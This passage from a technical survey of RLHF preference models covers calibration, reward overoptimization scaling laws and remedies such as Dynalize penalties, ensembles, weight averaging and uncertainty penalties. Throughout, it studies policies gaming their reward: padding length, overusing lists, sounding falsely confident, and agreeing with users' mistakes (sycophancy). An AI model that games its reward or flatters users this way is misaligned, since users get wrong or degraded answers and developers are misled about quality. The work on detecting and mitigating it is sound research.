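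Model A had about a third of B's ECE, but it also separated successes from failures better, by 0.095 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the collapse. The separation figures also pool attempts at different tasks, so B's lower figure may come partly from scores that are too high on one task and too low on another. Such errors wouldn't affect an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task.

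Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating calibration. They trained models on the same amount of data with different ratios of successful to failed attempts and tested them on attempts by one coding agent:

| Successes to failures in training | Separation | ECE | Success rate with best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0 |
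| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2 |

Between the first row and the last, the ECE more than quadrupled while separation and selection got only slightly worse. Training mostly on failures probably lowers all the scores, which damages calibration much more than ranking. Shum and colleagues do not report using these five models as rewards, which would have tested more cleanly how much calibration alone matters.

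In theory, the harm from miscalibration depends on how training uses the score. When the preference score is the only reward, standard GRPO cancels an error that makes every margin too large by the same factor. Otherwise, the error can weaken the KL penalty or give the score too much influence relative to other rewards. If the score must pass a fixed threshold, errors in both its scale and its level matter.

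Uneven miscalibration can harm even standard GRPO. Suppose four completions should score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the preference model gives them 0, 1, 2 and 12. The order is right, but the advantage of the third completion changes from 0.45 to −0.36, so the update discourages a completion that is better than average.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggest that a steady error does less damage. The company's judge had about half the ECE of the ordinary one, yet the policies trained with the two judges scored 76.8% and 75.5%, a difference that could be noise. Both judges gave rewards that were too low by a fairly constant amount on average, and GRPO removes any part of that error shared by a whole group.

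Misranking causes harm under all of these methods because the update encourages the worse completion, and correcting the temperature can increase this harm. For example, with a reference score of 1, PAR gives the nonsense completion that scored 12 a reward of 1.00 and the good one that scored 3 a reward of 0.88. A temperature of 3.5 changes these rewards to 0.96 and 0.64, which increases the nonsense completion's advantage. This can happen even if the temperature is right on average, because it spreads out rewards that the sigmoid would otherwise make nearly equal.

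Overconfidence is easy to confuse with preferring the wrong completion, because some papers use one name for both. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests preference models on pairs that differ in a single feature, such as length or vagueness, and calls the rate at which the models disagree with people the "miscalibration rate". For vague text and for jargon the rate was above 50%, so the models favoured the wrong completion more often than the right one. A positive temperature can't correct this because it doesn't change which completion a model prefers. At best, it shrinks the margins towards zero, which lowers the confidence towards 0.5 and leaves the policy with almost no reward signal from those pairs.

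## How a policy in training exploits the model's errors

A preference model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still make a policy worse, because training makes high-scoring completions more common and so favours the ones the model overrates.

### The selection effect

Suppose a completion's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we draw 16 completions and keep the one with the highest score, its average score is about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to that score because they have the same spread, so the chosen completion has an average quality and an average error of about 1.25 each. Choosing by true quality would have given an average quality of 1.77.

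Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality $q$ and error $e$, both centred on zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid \text{score}]=\text{score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the error has twice the standard deviation of the quality, only a fifth of a high score reflects quality. But quality still rises with the score. It can fall only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

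Suppose 90% of the starting model's completions are ordinary, with a quality of 1, and 9.9% are good, with a quality of 2. The preference model scores both kinds correctly, but it gives a score of 5 to the remaining 0.1%, which are empty flattery with a quality of 0. Each update multiplies a completion's probability by $e^{\text{score}/2}$ and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Real algorithms do this only approximately.

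| Updates | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Flattery (%) | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 4.5 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 2.18 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 15.9 | 64.6 | 3.74 | 0.51 |

The share of flattery grows at least fivefold in each of the first three updates, but flattery is at first too rare to outweigh the gain in good completions. Quality therefore improves before it collapses, while the score rises throughout. On pairs of unequal quality drawn from the starting model, this preference model picks the better completion about 99% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little warning.

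Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula for how much any such behaviour spreads under the best policy for a given KL weight $\beta$. If a share $p$ of the starting model's completions show the behaviour, that share changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among completions that show the behaviour, $m_0$ is the average among those that don't, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. Two updates in the table correspond to $\beta=1$. Then $m_1=148.4$, $m_0=3.18$ and $Z=3.33$, and the formula gives a rise of 4.4 percentage points, as in the table.

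Because $m_1$ is an average of exponentials, a few very high scores can dominate it, so a behaviour can spread even if completions that show it score lower on average than the rest. At the idealized optimum, a behaviour the starting model never shows can't appear, because $p(1-p)$ is zero. But a real network shares its weights across completions and may generalize to text it had almost no chance of writing before. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n sampling, where a power of the completion's rank takes the place of the exponential.

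### The formulas of 2022

Measuring the full rise and fall with human judges would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter preference model from the InstructGPT project instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of completions with this "gold" model, always marking the higher-scoring completion as preferred. They then trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against these models. All the preference models were left-to-right networks with a scalar head.

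They measured the policy's distance from its start as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted the gain in gold score with one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the KL weight. The $\alpha$ term is the gain from following the score, and the $\beta$ term is the growing loss from the score's errors. The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the net gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the net gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

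Best-of-n has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so we can convert a given KL into a number of samples. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at a KL of 4, or about 150 samples. It returns to its starting level at a KL of 16, which would take about 24 million samples. Few developers would draw that many, but a reinforcement-learning run can continue well past the peak in its gold score.

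Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot be accurate near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger preference models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely depended on size, so a larger model mainly delayed the decline and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, adding comparisons helped, but four passes through the same ones did not.

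A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better completions than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL distance. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

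Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

The gold model can't reveal every problem, because it belongs to the same family as the models trained on its labels, and any mistake it shares with them counts as quality in this experiment. Gao and colleagues also note that the set-up leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want.

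### What later work confirmed and revised

Human judges have since seen the same rise and fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that a policy trained with ordinary PPO had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, while its preference score kept rising.

The exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that fit a policy to comparisons without a separate preference model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The results therefore support the rise and fall in quality more strongly than the formula's logarithmic term.

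Not every imperfect score produces this curve, since a constant error changes no ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to quality.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Under their assumptions, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

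$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The first term appears because comparisons can only help the policy choose among the completions they cover, and the expected maximum of $M$ normal draws grows about as fast as $\sqrt{\log M}$. A developer should therefore raise the KL limit with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more.

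The tests of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. For the smallest preference model, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a curve in $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%. Very slow growth is therefore well supported, but the square root around the logarithm is harder to confirm, although paired tests favoured it for the larger models.

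The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted completions from a fixed model, leaving human labels and policy training to future work.

### Length, lists and confident wording

The best-known shortcut is to write longer responses, and the policy trained on GRM-llama-3B did this until its responses averaged 710 words. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias toward longer responses in five preference models, including OpenAssistant's DeBERTa cross-encoder. The test used a set of school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long.

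The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer left-to-right models were trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, and they ranked a padded correct answer below a short wrong one too often. A policy trained with such a model as its reward could learn to leave out useful explanation.

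Fein and colleagues largely removed the DeBERTa model's length preference by changing the vector $h$ that enters the final layer. They averaged $h$ over padded answers and over short ones, took the difference between the two averages, and removed the component along that direction from each new vector. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five corrected models each chose among 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The study did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

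Formatting is harder to judge because people like some of it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, four left-to-right preference models favoured a version rewritten as a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. In a sample of their training data, people had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. The 89.5% and 65.5% figures come from different sets of text, so the gap between them isn't a clean measure of how much the models exaggerate the human preference. Still, a modest preference in the data can become a bonus that the policy gets for formatting on every prompt, including those where a paragraph would be better.

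The same study shows that preference models can rely on features that don't appeal to people. Across the five features tested, an increase in a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

A policy can also raise its score by sounding sure, whether or not it is right. Fein and colleagues put a phrase of doubt in front of some answers. All five models they tested preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same answer with it, and adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

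### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues measured agreement by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions that the preference model answered correctly without the suggestion, which rules out cases where deferring to the user might be sensible. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which each model then favoured the suggested answer.

| Preference model | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
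|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63 | 60 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43 | 84 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24 | 96 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58 | 100 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31 | 89 |

The DeBERTa model followed wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, so the correctness of an answer had little influence on its scores once the user had suggested one. A newer and larger network doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the 8-billion-parameter AllenAI model also had it. Removing a single direction from $h$, which worked for length, could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

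Shapira and colleagues connected this preference to the effects of optimization. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 completions that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public preference models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing completions had the higher average score. This figure does not indicate how often a policy would endorse the mistake, because they used instructions to produce equal numbers of each kind of completion.

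In a best-of-n test with a different language model, drawing more samples made the selected answer more likely to endorse the user's mistake on prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the other prompts. A policy trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its starting model did.

In the theory, the preference comes from comparisons between a completion that endorses a falsehood and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, endorsement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing it are positive. Suppose people choose endorsement 60% of the time on nine such pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth. The average log-odds are $(9\times0.41-4.60)/10\approx-0.09$, so correction gets the higher average score. A few comparisons in which people firmly reject a falsehood can therefore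 outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. However, average scores determine the direction of change only when optimization is weak.

Replacing human judges with a language model that follows written principles may not remove the preference for flattery and undue agreement. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the choices of a Gemma model guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages both. The fitted reward still gave credit for them.

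### When a penalty moves the problem

A developer who knows about a shortcut can subtract a penalty for it from the reward, but the policy may learn a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 600 steps of GRPO, using the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

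The penalty shortened the completions as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open factual questions correctly, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Neither change occurred without the penalty, so the preference score alone did not cause them.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Shortening alone could explain part of it more simply. At 4 points per 100 tokens, cutting 300 tokens is worth 12 points, and very short answers have little room to express doubt or to include reasoning that would catch a mistake. Either way, measuring length would not detect what the policy had lost.

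They also prove that no test on a fixed set of completions can tell whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the test includes each completion's true quality. The difference appears only in the newly trained policy's completions. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

### Two hundred steps on a preference model alone

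Baldo and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of a policy exploiting a preference model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing a short story. Each run lasted 200 steps, and each step used 32 prompts with 16 completions per prompt.

For counselling, the reward was the model fitted to psychologists' preferences, and the prompts came from 10,000 private conversations. For stories, the reward was a public 8-billion-parameter model trained on readers' preferences, and there were about 12,400 prompts. Separate benchmarks measured quality. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients, and a language model rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model rates 96 stories, and the final score is out of 100.

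| Reward | Counselling: peak | Counselling: step 200 | Writing: peak | Writing: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the preference model was the only reward, its score kept rising on both tasks after quality had begun to fall. In counselling, the rating for natural, unformulaic communication fell the most, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 late in training.

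The completions had become repetitive. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's reasoning before each story also became repetitive, although the preference model did not score it. The share of this reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the internet forum where the prompts originated, rose from 1% to 59%.

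Beginning a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when the policy does it repeatedly, and a preference model that scores one completion at a time can't detect repetition across conversations. Baldo and colleagues tested whether including the policy's earlier replies in the preference model's input would help. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the preference model scored each reply together with the earlier ones. Quality still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits returned.

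### Penalties written during training

Their remedy, Dynalize, looks for such habits while the policy trains. It has three parts.

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent completions, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for a harmful habit that the preference model seems to reward and writes a description of it. The description must cite examples from at least two prompts.
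2. A second check discards the description if an existing penalty already covers the habit. Otherwise it joins the active list. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled completions trigger it any longer.
3. A smaller language model judges every new completion against the whole list in one pass. Each habit it finds costs the completion 0.5 points.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. One for asking several questions at once was added at step 37, and one for conversational filler, including "Okay, so", was added at step 47. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common, just as they had without Dynalize, until a penalty covered them. At the end of training without penalties, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 penalized habits, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize.

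Quality was higher on both tasks, but the table shows that it still fell from its peak. A careful developer training with the preference model alone could have stopped at the best checkpoint, so that checkpoint is a fairer comparison. Dynalize's final policy beat it by 0.11 on counselling and 1.6 on writing. These gains are modest, and the counselling result comes from one run with penalties and one without.

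The method takes more compute because the judge reads all 512 completions at every step, or about 102,000 over the run. The larger model runs only about 40 times, in the background, so it does not delay training. Dynalize also can't prevent a habit from starting. If 1% of completions show a habit, a sample of 32 contains only 0.3 examples of it on average.

Finding a habit early matters because GRPO cancels a penalty that all 16 completions receive. If 60% of a group begin with "Okay", the penalty lowers the advantage of those replies by 0.2 and raises that of the others by 0.3. A penalty for "galactic" added at the end of the writing run would have had little effect, because hardly any stories lacked the word.

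The penalties also depend on the language models' judgement of what is harmful. Some of them target behaviour that could be good counselling in moderation, such as restating what the patient said or adding "tell me if this misses the mark" to an interpretation. Penalising such caveats could teach the policy to sound more certain than it should, as the length penalty did in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

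GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient in the counselling benchmark and judged both benchmarks, so its biases could also have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's lead late in training was 0.45 in GLM 5.2's ratings, and 0.46 and 0.64 in the other two models' ratings. A bias peculiar to GLM 5.2 is therefore unlikely to explain the counselling result, but all three models could share a bias. Baldo and colleagues did not report a similar check for the stories.

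Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the preference model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from completions generated during training, choosing a preferred reply that triggered no penalties and a rejected one that triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, trained a new preference model and used it as the only reward to train another policy. Quality again rose and then fell while the score kept climbing. Most of the habits that Dynalize found with the new model differed from the earlier ones.

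The original and retrained preference models had almost the same accuracy on test pairs, 78.48% and 78.61%. The retraining was limited because the preferred replies also had to score in the top quarter according to the original model. The new pairs could train the preference model to reject the 20 known habits, but they also carried over the original model's other preferences.

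## Ensembles, uncertainty estimates and retraining as remedies

Dynalize penalizes habits only after a language model has identified them. A more general remedy is to estimate how reliable each score is. When a score is uncertain, a developer can lower the reward, so that the policy gains less from writing such text, or retrain the preference model on data that reduces the uncertainty. A single raw score gives little indication of its reliability. The energy score is meant to extract that information, but it detects unfamiliar text only weakly.

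### Scoring with several preference models

An ensemble is a set of preference models trained for the same task. Training on comparisons pushes the models towards similar rankings of text that resembles the training data, but leaves them freer to differ on other text. Disagreement between them is therefore a sign that the training comparisons did not determine the score.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to turn $k$ scores into one reward:

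$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement between the models lowers the reward. Suppose four models give a completion scores of 5, 4, 5 and −2. The mean is 3 and the minimum is −2. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 4 and 25, so the variance is 8.5, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the third rule gives $3-4.25=-1.25$.

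The table compares this completion (A) with two others for the same prompt. B is a sound answer, and C is a bad answer that all four models score too highly.

| Completion | Four scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: disputed | 5, 4, 5, −2 | 3 | −2 | −1.25 |
| B: sound | 2, 2, 1.5, 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| C: overrated by all | 6, 6, 5.5, 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.94 |

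The mean ranks A above B, but the two cautious rules reverse that order. With $\lambda=0.1$, A would get 2.15 and B 1.99, so a weak penalty would keep A ahead of B. C comes first under every rule, because the models agree about it.

The minimum and the variance also require the models' scores to share a zero point. If the fourth model's scores for this prompt were all 10 points lower, the minimum would always be the fourth model's score and the other three would have no influence. The mean does not have this problem, because a constant shift for a prompt cancels out of the advantages. Centring each model's scores during training reduces the problem for the other rules, and subtracting each model's own score for a reference completion removes it.

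### What ensembles fixed, and what they missed

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-model method to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. A public 7-billion-parameter preference model took the place of human judges. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five models trained on the same 46,000 comparisons, differing only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

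With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 completions, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over single models by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, neither cautious rule prevented the decline by itself, but combining either rule with a KL penalty weight of 0.01 did, without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited how much the policy improved.

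With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the reward was their mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule with $\lambda=0.1$. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards text on which the models disagreed. Ensembles of four and five models usually performed about the same, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

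An ensemble of five models needs five passes per completion, so a training step with 512 completions needs 2,560 passes instead of 512. Generating the completions usually takes longer than scoring them, so memory for the five models may be a harder constraint than the extra passes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They suspected that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would make the same mistakes, so they pretrained five T5 networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each network five times.

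The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on pairs like those in their training data. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of the same 16 completions, their choices differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

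Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better. The table shows win rates over the starting model when each reward was used to pick the best of 64 summaries. These results use the 3-billion-parameter models and the mean rule, with a larger preference model as the judge.

| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3 |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0 |

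Under PPO, the judge's scores often fell during heavy optimization against a single reward model, and rarely fell with an ensemble of differently pretrained models. However, the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Ratings from the language model PaLM 2, which was not trained on them, showed quality declining in more cases.

The remaining failures came from errors that the models shared. On assistant conversations, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected completions in the data contained lists, so the labels showed no clear preference for them. After PPO, about 50% of outputs contained lists with three of the five individual models and with the ensemble. On summaries, training against the ensemble doubled the length and the amount of copied text. When the reward was factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer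 chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad completions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same direction. They checked these habits using the mean of the models' scores. The minimum score might have done somewhat better on lists, because two of the five models rewarded them less strongly. But in their main tests, the method of combining scores made little difference, and the minimum was generally the worst.

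The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and random errors don't systematically favour long answers or lists. Human comparisons and shared training methods can give every ensemble member such biases, which averaging cannot remove. Pretraining the members differently reduces the overlap in their biases but is expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained networks, so other developers can avoid that expense if a T5 model of up to 3 billion parameters is good enough.

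### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one principle. They treat a completion's score as a random variable $r$ with distribution $p$, which for an ensemble gives each model's score equal probability. They then imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, at a price that grows with the KL divergence between them. The reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

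$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The algebra is the same as for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is $Q^*(r)\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, and substituting it gives

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the result is the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. Between these limits, expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

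$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\dots$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance. The later terms vanish if the scores are normally distributed. The variance rule is then exact with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the weight of the ordinary KL penalty, which leaves no extra constant to tune. For completion A, the exact formula and the two-term version give these rewards:

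| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.01 | 2.15 |
| 1 | −0.62 | −1.25 |
| 0.1 | −1.86 | −39.5 |
| 0.01 | −1.99 | −422 |

The two agree when $\beta$ is large. When $\beta$ is 0.01, the KL weight in most of Coste and colleagues' main runs, the two-term version gives a reward hundreds of points below the lowest of the four scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that this reward can fall below the minimum, but still recommend the two-term version as the default for small ensembles, because a few models give poor estimates of the later terms. The variance estimate is also poor, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

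The values of $\lambda$ that worked for Coste and colleagues, 0.1 and 0.5, correspond to $\beta$ values of 5 and 1. Tying $\lambda$ to a KL weight of 0.01 would make $\lambda$ 50. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two constants control different things and need not be equal, and they report no experiments. Until someone tests the link, tuning $\lambda$ separately is safer.

Penalizing uncertainty is a choice. A Bayesian derivation that averages over the uncertainty, without an adversary, gives $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which scores completions whose rewards are uncertain above their mean reward. The cautious formula is preferable because training pushes the policy toward text that the reward model overrates.

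### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Most of a preference model's computation produces the vector $h$, so several final layers can share one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three final layers on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter network with three complete models and with ordinary PPO. The paper scored the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The shared version avoided much of the decline under ordinary PPO and reached gold scores similar to the full ensemble's. It also needed one epoch of training, while each full model was trained for three.

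Scoring still takes one pass per completion, and for a network the size of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa each extra final layer would add only about a thousand weights. But the final layers all receive the same $h$, so if the network represents a fluent wrong answer the same way as a right one, none of them can score the two answers differently.

LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen network, let ensemble members differ in earlier layers as well as the final one. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on preference models built from specialized subnetworks, cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters were harder to exploit than ensembles of final layers. The members save memory by sharing one copy of the main weights, but each set of adapters normally needs its own forward pass.

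**WARM.** Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the models' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune several preference models from the same pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout settings, and sometimes from different checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning. If model $i$ has weights $\phi_i$, the new model has the average $\bar\phi$. For weights that are close together,

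$$r_{\phi_i}\approx r_{\bar\phi}+\nabla r_{\bar\phi}\cdot(\phi_i-\bar\phi)$$

The differences $\phi_i-\bar\phi$ add up to zero, so the averaged model's score is approximately the mean of the ensemble's scores. Computing it needs only one forward pass, rather than one for each model.

Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on summaries, with a large PaLM model supplying the preference labels. A policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single preference model 79.4% of the time, as measured by the same kind of labels. Averaging more models raised the peak in quality and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging also keeps what the models have in common and discards wrong labels that each model memorized individually, which averaging the scores does not do.

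An averaged model returns a single score, so it can't be used to measure disagreement among its members. The members must also share their pretraining, because averaging separately pretrained networks generally doesn't work. This rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. In tests by Fu and colleagues, an average of five models prevented a collapse in the first epoch but did worse than PAR.

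**A Bayesian final layer.** Training normally finds one set of final weights $w$. A Bayesian treatment instead estimates a distribution over the weights that fit the comparisons. With $h$ fixed, the final layer is a logistic regression, and a standard approximation gives the weights a normal distribution with covariance $S$, where

$$S^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_j \sigma(m_j)\big(1-\sigma(m_j)\big)\,d_j d_j^{\top},\qquad d_j=h_{w,j}-h_{l,j}$$

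Here $j$ indexes the training pairs, $m_j$ is the margin, $d_j$ is the difference between the two completions' vectors, and $\tau$ is a positive constant that keeps the weights from becoming too large. The variance of a completion's score is $h^{\top}Sh$, which is small when $h$ points in a direction where the comparisons contained many informative differences.

Suppose $h$ has two entries, the comparisons varied mostly in the first, and $S$ has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal. A completion with $h=(3,0)$ has a score variance of 0.09, and one with $h=(0,3)$ has a variance of 9. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first loses 0.045 points and the second loses 4.5.

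As Hahami and colleagues note, this needs one pass and one matrix-vector product. With 1,024 entries in $h$, the product takes about a million multiplications, which is negligible compared with the pass. But the method can miss well-known shortcuts. Comparisons usually include many pairs of answers that differ in length, so a model that has wrongly learned to favour long answers would do so with a small variance.

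A network can also output a distribution of scores directly. Hahami and colleagues describe one method that learns the quantiles of the reward and trains the policy on the lower ones, and another that extends the Bradley-Terry model to give each pair a distribution of rewards. Both need only one forward pass and a larger final layer.

A wide predicted distribution may mean that people disagree, not that the model lacks data. If, of the two replies to the panicking presenter, 70% of people prefer the warm one and 30% prefer the blunt one, more comparisons will not remove the spread. Lowering the reward for such replies would push the policy towards bland answers that nobody strongly likes or dislikes. On unfamiliar text, the predicted width is also an extrapolation, so it can be wrong in the same way as the score.

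### Reweighting the old comparisons

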